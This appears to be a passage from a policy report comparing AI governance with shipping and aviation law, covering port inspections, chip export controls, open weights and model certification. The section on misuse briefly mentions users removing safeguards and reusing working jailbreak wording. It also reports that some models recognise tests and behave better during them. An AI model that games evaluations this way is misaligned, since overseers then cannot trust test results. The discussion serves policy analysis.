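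The law of the sea has a precedent that fits AI better than relying on a single flag state. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to Europe from ships anchored outside territorial waters. Article 109 of UNCLOS lets several states prosecute such unauthorised broadcasting: the ship's flag state, the state where the installation is registered, the offender's own state, any state where people can receive the signal, and any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. An AI service also reaches many countries from one place, and a comparable rule would give F a firm legal basis for acting.

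But Article 109 only allows states to prosecute and does not require any of them to. If five states may prosecute, each can leave it to the other four. For AI, it would make sense to give one state a duty to act and let the others step in if it does not. A would be the best choice, because the developer is the only party in the case that can retrain the model or repair its safeguards.

A is badly placed to watch what people do with the model in D, though, so something like Article 83 bis could be useful. A and C could agree that C oversees the copies its cloud firm runs, and publish the agreement so that F knows whom to contact. In aviation, these agreements identify each aircraft by its serial number. Because a developer may supply the same model through several cloud firms at once, an AI agreement would have to identify each deployment and who can change or stop it.

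None of this holds once the developer releases the model's weights. If the user in E downloads the model and runs it at home, C and D are no longer involved. A can still order the developer to stop distributing the model, but the order does not affect copies that people already have. That leaves E and F, and a careful criminal will operate from a state that does not cooperate.

### Attribution through cloud firms and markets

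Data centres are often run by companies from another country, so a rule based on where the servers are would often make a different government responsible than a rule based on who runs them. Richardson and colleagues collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the US share of investment was 56 percent. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of investment across all projects.

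The paper combines this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on US soil. Adding US operators' share of the rest gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), so the US government could claim some authority over about 76 percent of world capacity.

That figure is rough. Investment is only a stand-in for computing capacity, and China probably has more data centres than public sources show. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36 percent of the investment, and their calculation counts all of that as non-American. If US firms ran the same share of the unidentified part as of the identified part, their share of the total would be about 89 percent. Better data on China could lower that estimate.

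A legal claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the result depends on whether the company cooperates, how the host state reacts and what the two governments have agreed. Many countries build data centres at home to depend less on foreigners, and might not welcome a rule that makes the United States answerable for what happens inside them. Still, a cloud firm can switch the system off remotely in an emergency, which no flag state can do to a ship at sea.

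The EU's AI Act instead applies according to where a model is offered. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

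This guarantees the EU a contact, which F did not have in the example. It also avoids competition between registries, since a company cannot escape the duty by moving its headquarters. But the representative may be a small firm with no access to the model's weights, so its usefulness depends on what the Commission can do to the developer. The Commission can impose fines and order a model off the EU market, and a developer that earns a lot of money in Europe will take that seriously.

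The rule does little for F if the model was never on sale there. If F is an EU country and the developer sells only to customers in E, the developer does not have to appoint a representative, even though the victims in F are just as badly off. Other parts of the Act cover AI systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. These might apply to the user in E, but they are unlikely to deter someone who is robbing a bank.

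### Would AI escape more easily than ships?

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would treat national laws as the very rich treat tax laws. In his example, a firm wants to produce misinformation for a political party in a neighbouring country, but the law in the firm's own country forbids it. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy rules, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum argues that shipowners have escaped regulation through flags of convenience even though ships are enormous and easy to track, so the owners of something digital should be even harder to constrain.

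Ships in open registries still face oversight. Most of the fleet is in these registries, several of the biggest are respectable, and ports inspect ships regardless of flag. The shadow fleet is a failure of this system, but its owners put up with sanctions, detentions and a new flag every few months, which a business with ordinary customers, lenders and insurers would find hard.

Offering a lax flag does not always earn a small state much money, although Nussbaum also says that small states profit handsomely from it. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands registry in 2024 alone, yet the government expected the registry to bring in only NZ$66,000 a year, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho. When sanctioning governments applied pressure, Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel from their registers, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds.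 A small state that offered itself as an AI haven would face similar pressure and might give in as quickly.

Frontier AI developers would probably find it harder than shipowners to escape a state's rules by switching jurisdictions. A shipowner can change flag without moving the ship or the crew. A frontier developer needs huge data centres, scarce chips, specialised staff and paying customers, which few places can offer. The few companies that do this work are mostly in the United States and China. If one of them moved its headquarters to Bermuda, the US government could still reach it through American cloud firms, and the EU could reach it through European sales. Nussbaum conceded that the most effective systems in 2023 belonged to large firms with a lot to lose.

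Evidence of AI companies moving to avoid regulation is thin. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, warns that developers may shift their work to countries with lighter rules, but gives no example of one that has. Nussbaum's article cites OpenAI, which temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over a regulatory dispute. The company left a market and then came back, which suggests that a country with customers has some power over a developer based elsewhere. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, since few countries had strict rules to avoid until recently.

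Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off for governments. Differing national rules let companies shop around for a jurisdiction, but they also split the market, which is costly for everyone. Lancieri expects some like-minded countries to form clubs with common rules, though national rivalry will hinder this. A club that included the main developers' home states could be small and still cover most frontier AI. A shipping club would need far more members, because an owner can register a ship with any of dozens of registries.

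Nussbaum's prediction holds up better for models behind the frontier. He expected models to become smaller, cheaper to run and available to less responsible organisations, and this has largely happened with open-weight models. Their users do not need a holding company in Bermuda, because nobody requires them to register anywhere. They resemble stateless ships more than ships under a flag of convenience, but a warship can stop a stateless ship and check its papers, while no authority has an equivalent way to find and inspect these users.

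The greater danger in frontier AI is a powerful state that shelters its own developers. European governments forced ships to stop using false flags, but many of those ships then registered in a country that those governments could not pressure into deregistering them. If the United States or China decided that a dangerous model was a national asset, its developer would not need to move abroad for protection. Any rule that made the developer's home state answer for the model would leave responsibility with a government that did not intend to act, and other countries could rely only on what they could stop within their own borders.

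## Finding a point where unsafe systems can be stopped

If Panama doesn't enforce safety rules on a bulk carrier registered there, other states can still stop the ship, because it has to unload somewhere. The port's state can send inspectors aboard and refuse to let the ship leave, while the owner still has to pay the crew and the bank. If the ship would earn $15,000 a day, a ten-day detention costs the owner $150,000 in lost earnings, before any repairs, which is a good reason to service the fire pumps even if Panama never inspects them.

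### An inspection in Rotterdam

The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, is the regional agreement that covers Rotterdam. Its members choose which ships to inspect by risk, using factors such as a ship's age, type and past inspections, and its flag's record. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) shows that from 2023 to 2025, inspections led to detention 1.3 percent of the time for ships under Norway's flag and 32 percent of the time for ships under Cameroon's.

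The inspectors start by checking the ship's certificates and the crew's papers and walking round the ship. If all is well, they leave. They need "clear grounds" to inspect further. Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025) says these may include evidence that the ship falls well short of the conventions, or a crew that does not know essential safety procedures. The inspectors may then order a fire drill or have the crew lower a lifeboat.

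Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency, which the owner must correct before the ship sails or by a later date. If sailing would endanger the people on board or threaten serious pollution, they detain the ship and inform Panama. They release it once the owner has dealt with the danger. The inspection result goes into a shared database and affects how soon inspectors will check the ship again. Ports in the region can also ban a ship after repeated detentions, and in 2025 they issued 19 bans.

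The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* covers the equivalent agreement in Asia and the Pacific. The United States runs its own inspections, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives the results.

| Region, 2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and the North Atlantic | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
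| Asia-Pacific | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |
| United States | 8,999 | 77 | 0.85% |

Asia-Pacific inspectors examined about two-thirds of the 30,046 ships that visited the region, but detention rates are a poor measure of how safe ships are. The region's rate fell to 2.31 percent in 2021, when the pandemic limited inspections, and reached 4.32 percent in 2023. The fleet is very unlikely to have become almost twice as dangerous in that time. Inspectors also find more of whatever they look for. During a 2025 campaign on ballast water, the number of deficiencies they found in that area tripled.

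A better test is whether the same ships improve after an inspection. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, studied Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001, controlling for differences such as the ships' age, type and flag. They found that an inspection reduced the deficiencies reported at the next one by 63 percent. Some of that may be chance, since a ship inspected in an unusually bad state will tend to look better next time anyway. But the effect is large and consistent with what owners stand to lose.

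Fewer deficiencies do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites the region's falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that inspections work. But the organisation is judging its own work, and newer ships or better navigation equipment could also have reduced casualties.

Some ships avoid inspection altogether. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. The law of the sea generally allows this, because foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters. Politics also hinders the sharing of records. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in 2022, and the Asia-Pacific database, which is in Moscow, has a link to the European one that is currently out of use.

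### Permission to fly

States have more control over aircraft, because there is no right of innocent passage through the air. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, the Portuguese airline needs Brazil's permission even to fly a scheduled service over the country without landing. States usually grant this permission through agreements between governments, and many have joined a separate 1944 agreement under which they let each other's scheduled airlines fly over without landing.

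Article 5 gives more freedom to flights that are not part of a scheduled service, such as private jets. In principle they may cross a member state or stop for fuel without asking first, though the state may order them to land. Article 9 lets a state close certain areas for military reasons or public safety, as long as it treats similar foreign aircraft alike. Under Article 3 bis, in force since 1998, a state may order aircraft that enter without authority to land, but it must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

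Brazil can therefore refuse the airline before its first flight, while Dutch inspectors must wait for the ship to arrive. In both cases, the craft must enter the state's territory to do business there, the state can find it when it does, and the owner loses more by staying away than by complying.

A general-purpose AI model can harm a country without entering its territory. In the earlier example, a user in state E got help from a model on servers in D and robbed bank customers in F. Only network traffic aimed at the bank reached F, so F had nothing to detain. Someone has to stop such a system earlier, at one of the points in the table.

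| Point of control | What authorities can see | What they can refuse | Who controls it | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and export | Factories, sales, customs declarations | An export licence | A few companies and their governments | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, chips from other makers |
| Large data centres | Buildings, power use | Power, permits, permission to operate | The host state | Many smaller sites; a host state that protects its own |
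| Cloud providers | Customers, payments, hours of computing | An account | The provider, its home state and the host state | Front companies, resellers, other providers |
| Release of weights | Plans that the developer must report | Permission to publish | The developer and its home state | Theft; every copy made after release |
| Online access | Apps, web addresses, traffic to known services | A connection or an app store listing | The state where the user lives | Tools that hide the user's location; models run at home |

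### Chips

The supply of AI chips is highly concentrated. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reported that the American company Nvidia led in designing them, Taiwan's TSMC dominated manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A handful of governments can therefore restrict the supply to everyone else, whereas dozens of coastal states can detain a ship.

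The United States uses this power mainly against China, and its policy changes often. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, relaxed the rules for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It allowed officials to consider license applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. The Federal Register version sets conditions on American supply, the buyer's security procedures and independent testing of the chips.

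In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened export controls on advanced chips again. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for American companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

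Chip export licences depend largely on who the buyer is. Dutch inspectors will release a Panamanian ship once the owner has repaired it, but a Chinese developer cannot get chips by making its model safer. Governments could attach safety conditions to chip exports, but so far the United States has used export controls for strategic competition, which makes it harder to persuade China that they could serve a common safety regime.

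The November rule also addresses a gap in the controls, which let a company that could not import a chip rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this practice as the reason for the rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, and that operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

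The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The chip in the European Commission's example scores about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them. Together they would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to frontier training, but it doesn't stop a customer from renting sixteen chips for an afternoon to fine-tune away a model's safeguards.

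Smuggling is a larger leak. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but differences in how the two countries record goods in transit might too, so the data suggest smuggling without proving it.

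If the $3 billion figure is right, it would buy 75,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including the rest of the server. That is almost thirty times the number needed to pass the EU's threshold in 90 days. A single buyer with all of them could do a very large training run, though smugglers probably supply many buyers.

Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that were labelled as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure, of servers declared as electrical parts. Together the two shipments were worth roughly $25 million, less than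 1 percent of the suspected $3 billion. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a port that caught so small a share of unsafe ships would do little to deter their owners.

China can also make its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls have probably helped keep that gap wide, but they also give China a strong reason to close it.

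### Data centres and cloud providers

The Horinger estimate shows that outsiders can assess a big data centre without its owner's help. The state that hosts the data centre can also inspect it, refuse it a power connection or order it to shut down. But few states host one. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered computing. Only 30 countries had any with AI chips, and China and the United States had 49 of the 101 locations. Nvidia's H100, the most powerful chip in the study, was available only in the United States and the Netherlands.

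The numbers have surely changed since then, and the census left out private data centres. Still, most countries cannot expect to control frontier AI through data centres within their borders. A coastal state with no merchant fleet can protect itself by inspecting foreign ships, but a country with no AI data centres has nothing similar to inspect.

Some host states also depend on the country that supplies the chips. In November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled as the industry awaited possible American controls. The threat of losing future chips can pressure a whole country, much as the threat of detention pressures a shipowner. The threat is weaker against a country that makes its own chips.

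Cloud providers know who pays and how much computing each customer uses, and they can close an account within minutes. Ansari assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting the use of AI models and finds that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. That rating covers only the technology, and it assumes a cooperative provider facing a user of low or medium ability. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the service itself.

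A customer who divides work among five AI providers shows each of them only part of it, unless the providers compare records. But a provider that inspects every request to catch dangerous ones also reads a great deal of harmless private material. Port inspectors face less of a privacy problem, since checking a ship's fire pumps reveals little about anyone's private life. A reasonable compromise would be to identify large customers and those who want the riskiest functions, and not inspect most other people's requests.

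### Why nobody can recall released weights

In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. Nearly 400 aircraft stopped flying within days. Each had registration marks and a known operator, and none could carry passengers without using an airport and air traffic control. An airline that ignored the order would have risked its licence and insurance. Regulators let the aircraft return after Boeing changed the design.

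Someone who has downloaded a model needs none of this. The example model's 200 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, occupy 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to download over a fast home connection. If tests later show that the model helps people break into hospital computer systems, the developer can take down the files and ask websites to do the same. Companies that value their reputation will probably stop using the model, but a criminal who has already downloaded it can keep using that copy.

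The developer also cannot repair the copies. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Aircraft owners, by contrast, cannot fly again until they complete mandatory repairs.

Control therefore has to come before release. A developer can still publish a model after waiting three months, but it cannot undo a release. This is a strong reason to test the most capable models before release, including by having evaluators try to remove the safeguards. It doesn't settle whether a given model should stay closed, because researchers can study open-weight models more freely, and countries without a frontier developer can use them without depending on an American or Chinese company. Blocking a release also achieves little if another equally capable model is already available.

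The developer's home state would have to do most of the checking, because other states may not learn of a release until the public does. The United States has no special export control to build on. Its November rule removed the export-control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, although the government had never enforced the earlier rule containing that category.

### Blocking a service

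A country can still try to block its residents from using a foreign AI service. Italy did so in spring 2023, when its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI cut off Italian users for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban.

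Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The study also found that the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly in Italy. This suggests, but does not prove, that many programmers were soon using ChatGPT again. If ordinary programmers could get round the ban in two days, it would not have delayed a determined criminal for long.

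South Korea tried a softer measure against the Chinese service DeepSeek in February 2025, suspending new downloads of its app over privacy concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. DeepSeek had also released the weights of its main models, so other companies could offer them without DeepSeek. Downloads resumed in April after the company revised its privacy policy.

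Both regulators got changes from a company that wanted users in their countries, much as an airline will change its practices to keep a route. Blocking is useful for getting such changes, but it would not have helped state F, because the person who attacked its bank was connecting from E.

### Training gets expensive while use gets cheap

Hardware controls affect training and use differently. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, and the leading companies' bills are rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That includes serving customers as well as training, but few organisations can spend close to that much.

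The price of using a finished model at a given level of performance has meanwhile fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest model that could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Its price fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents just under 18 months later, a factor of 725 when calculated from unrounded figures. A million answers would have cost about $300,000 at the start and $400 at the end.

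The price in this example fell unusually fast, by about 80-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports an average fall of 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by less than fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices usually fall between five- and tenfold a year.

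Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, seems to contradict this. Zhu finds that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halve each year, but that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Newer models reason at greater length, and the extra tokens they use for each task have cancelled out the lower price per token. The result also depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the quality measure.

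The findings are compatible because they concern different questions. A company that always buys the newest model may pay as much per task as before, while someone who needs only last year's abilities can choose the cheapest model that has them. The second case matters more for safety. If a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, an attacker needs only that ability and will wait for the price to fall. However, the 750-fold figure should not be applied directly to the cost of crime, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than a whole cyberattack.

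Models that are cheaper to run also need less hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier on benchmarks. A graphics card in someone's home does not show up in customs records, and its owner does not need a cloud company's approval to run a model on it.

### Which risks hardware controls cover

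Supporters of hardware controls reply that compute is physical, countable and concentrated. Data and algorithms can cross a border unnoticed, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, megawatts of power and a building to house them. This argument is strong for any danger that requires a lot of computing. The clearest case is a developer training a model more capable than any before it. Another is a company running millions of copies of a model at once, whether to serve customers or to carry out automated fraud across a country. A government with authority over the chips or the building can find such an operation, demand safety tests and shut it down.

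The case for chip controls is much weaker for small operations on a model that already exists, such as fine-tuning away its safeguards. Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model avoids the cost of training it. Chip controls also won't stop one person from using a downloaded model to write a convincing threat or plan a break-in.

Even for these risks, control over frontier training can give defenders some time. If the first model able to find a dangerous class of software flaws stays on its developer's servers for a year, banks and hospitals have a year to repair their systems before similar abilities become cheap and widely available. The developer or its government has to tell banks and hospitals about the flaws early in that year, including those in other countries.

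## Certifying a system that has no fixed use

A government that can stop the release of dangerous models still has to identify them. Aviation regulators make a similar decision about every new airliner before it carries passengers, starting from what the aircraft is for. Regulators can't start this way with a general-purpose model because it has no stated purpose.

### How an airliner design wins approval

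The French company that built the Portuguese airliner first needed a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design within stated operating limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues these for EU countries. Portugal's certificate of airworthiness came later and confirmed that one aircraft matched the approved design and was fit to fly.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must state what the aircraft and each of its systems should do, and in what conditions. The autopilot, for example, may have to hold altitude within a set number of feet. The aircraft as a whole has a maximum weight, a range of permitted speeds, a maximum altitude and rules about flying in icing conditions. The flight manual lists these limits, which form the aircraft's operating domain.

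Engineers then do a hazard analysis, working out how each function could fail and what would happen if it did. A broken reading light inconveniences one passenger, but an autopilot that pitches the nose down near the ground may kill everyone on board. Regulators sort failures by severity and set a tolerable probability for each class. Severity also determines how strictly the company must apply DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

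| Severity | Typical effect | Rough limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

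The figure of one in a billion is based on accident rates when regulators devised these limits. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. They also ruled that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

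No company can prove by flying that a system fails only once in a billion hours. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, it would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of flying day and night. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

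This calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software and instead requires more rigorous development and testing where a failure would be worse. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that no requirement explains. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an autopilot should disconnect when the pilot presses a button or when two sensors disagree, the tests must show that each can disconnect it without the other.

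Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents they attribute to design came from flawed requirements, written when engineers had missed or misjudged a hazard. In aviation, then, knowing what could go wrong in the world is harder than checking the code.

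Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It does not certify software separately, because a program that is safe in one aircraft may be lethal in another. Certifying an AI model independently of where it is used would therefore go beyond what the FAA does for software.

Later changes to the design need approval too. The manufacturer can apply to amend its type certificate, while another company that wants to add something, such as an internet antenna, applies for a supplemental type certificate. If a change is significant, the regulator normally applies its latest safety rules, but parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect can stay under the older rules.

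### An AI system that finds the runway

An AI system built into an aircraft has a much narrower job than a general-purpose model. Suppose the French company adds a camera and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to find the runway and guide the aircraft towards it. The company can state the network's function, which is to report the runway's position to within two metres. It can also state the operating domain, such as the last five kilometres before landing at 40 listed airports, in daylight and clear weather. The worst hazard is that the network reports a position 50 metres to one side and nobody notices.

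Even this system fits DO-178C badly. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular group of weights as they can to lines of code. But they can add a guard, a simpler system that checks the network's output. The guard here compares the position estimated from the camera with the one from satellite navigation, and abandons the landing if they differ by more than ten metres.

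Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 landings and the guard misses one such error in 100,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a billion landings. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot just assume independence. The camera system and the guard might both use the same faulty airport map. But engineers know to look for such shared causes, and if doubts remain, the regulator can restrict the system to aiding a pilot who can see the runway.

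A ship's collision-avoidance system is harder to certify because the ship may meet fishing boats that do not broadcast their position and crews that ignore the rules. But the system's designers still know what it has to do, how quickly the ship can turn and which waters it will sail in.

### The same steps for a general-purpose model

Now take the model with 200 billion weights from the earlier example, and suppose its developer also sells access to it online.

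| Step | Runway system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Report the runway's position to within two metres | Respond helpfully to any request, which is too vague to verify |
| Operating domain | Listed airports, daylight, clear weather | **No answer:** users bring any task from any setting |
| Hazards | A short list, headed by an unnoticed false position | An open list, from a wrong drug dose to a bank robbery |
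| Tolerable failure rate | One in a billion landings | **No answer:** the severity of a mistake depends on the use |
| Assurance | Simulation, test flights, an independent guard | Tests of selected abilities, with filters as partial guards |
| Approval | For one aircraft type within its domain | **No answer:** there is no stated use to approve |
| Changes | Test again against the same requirements | **No answer:** there are no complete requirements to test against |

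Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two causes of the difficulty. The first is that the model learned its behaviour, which makes that behaviour hard to specify and verify. The runway system shares this problem. The second is that the developer doesn't know where people will use the model, so the developer cannot do the earlier steps, such as hazard analysis, and leaves them to whoever builds a product with the model.

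A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise discharge letters knows what counts as an error and which errors could kill, and it can have a doctor check every drug dose. The hospital can then make an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to include the strongest doubts and the answers to them. They also want it to give separate judgments of how often the system will fail dangerously and how confident the assessors are in that estimate. They think current AI testing, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), gives very low confidence. They recommend guards, independent backup systems and plans for recovery, and they want developers to work through representative uses in detail.

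One objection to the habit of fixing a risky model mainly by training it further is that this makes the unreliable part responsible for its own safety. Developers also run separate filters on requests and answers, which are closer to an independent guard. But a guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Comparing the positions of two aircraft or ships is easy, while judging whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner may be harder than answering it.

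### Rules that assume a task

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the legal side in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Lawmakers developed many AI rules for systems with a single task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. A tester can hold back past loans with known outcomes and count how many the system predicts correctly. The test has an obvious target, it covers the intended use, and a second tester can repeat it.

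Testing a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. Evaluators often give it multiple-choice questions that do not resemble the work people use it for, and a different prompt or some fine-tuning can change the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a robust test of the model alone cannot show what harm it will do in a particular workplace. They doubt the approach of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before they released it.

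They also argue that a rule for every use of a model can address only what those uses have in common. This is usually a technical property, such as the compute used in training. The resulting regulation is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign once a second company has fine-tuned a model, because nobody can neatly divide the model's behaviour between that company and the original developer. If a car's brakes fail, by contrast, a court can usually separate the brake maker's part from the rest of the car.

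Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on uses and their consequences. This approach suits banks and hospitals, which authorities already supervise and which could lose their licences. It is much less useful against people who use AI to commit crimes, because they won't apply for approval.

The paper accepts rules for the model itself if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and regulating the model would do more good than harm. It says catastrophic misuse may meet these conditions. For biological weapons, it adds that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, all of which governments can control. A cyberattacker needs little more than a computer, so the case for testing models is stronger for cyberattack abilities.

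### Misuse, behaviour under test and later changes

Aircraft certification assumes a trained crew that wants to land safely. AI developers have to expect users who try to get around the safeguards, which makes failure rates misleading. If testers send a model a million harmful requests and it refuses all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than three in a million similar requests. But an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Once he finds wording that works, he can keep using it and post it online for others.

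Ordinary errors also add up across many requests. Even if a million routine requests produced no dangerous answers, the true rate could be almost three in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day might then give nearly 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

Researchers have also found that some models can recognise a test and behave better in it than they otherwise would, which makes the results less informative. Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to use tests that closely resemble normal work and to check what the model does after release.

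New tools can make a model more dangerous after it has been tested, even if its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects of fine-tuning are also often unpredictable. A company can usually connect a model to new tools without anyone's permission, whereas an airline that fitted new engines to its aircraft would need approval before the next flight.

A regulator could approve a specific combination of weights, tools and safeguards, and require new tests when the developer makes a listed change to any of them. This is feasible for a model that stays on the developer's servers. For an open-weight model, evaluators would have to test it with its safeguards removed and the best available tools added.

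### Amodei's four hazards

Amodei's FAA-style proposal avoids having to approve every use by limiting the mandatory tests for models above the compute threshold to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Qualified outsiders would run the tests. The government could block a model only if it judged, based on the results, that one of these risks was unacceptable, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

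A government agency could do the testing itself, or it could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. Developers would also have to:

- protect their weights from theft and regularly attack their own defences to find weaknesses;
- work with the government against major attackers;
- promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei had thought such rules were premature, when it was unclear how the risks would appear or how to test for them. He supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. He says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of his company's models, showed that disclosure was no longer enough.

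Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the full report and access to the developer's most capable models, then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

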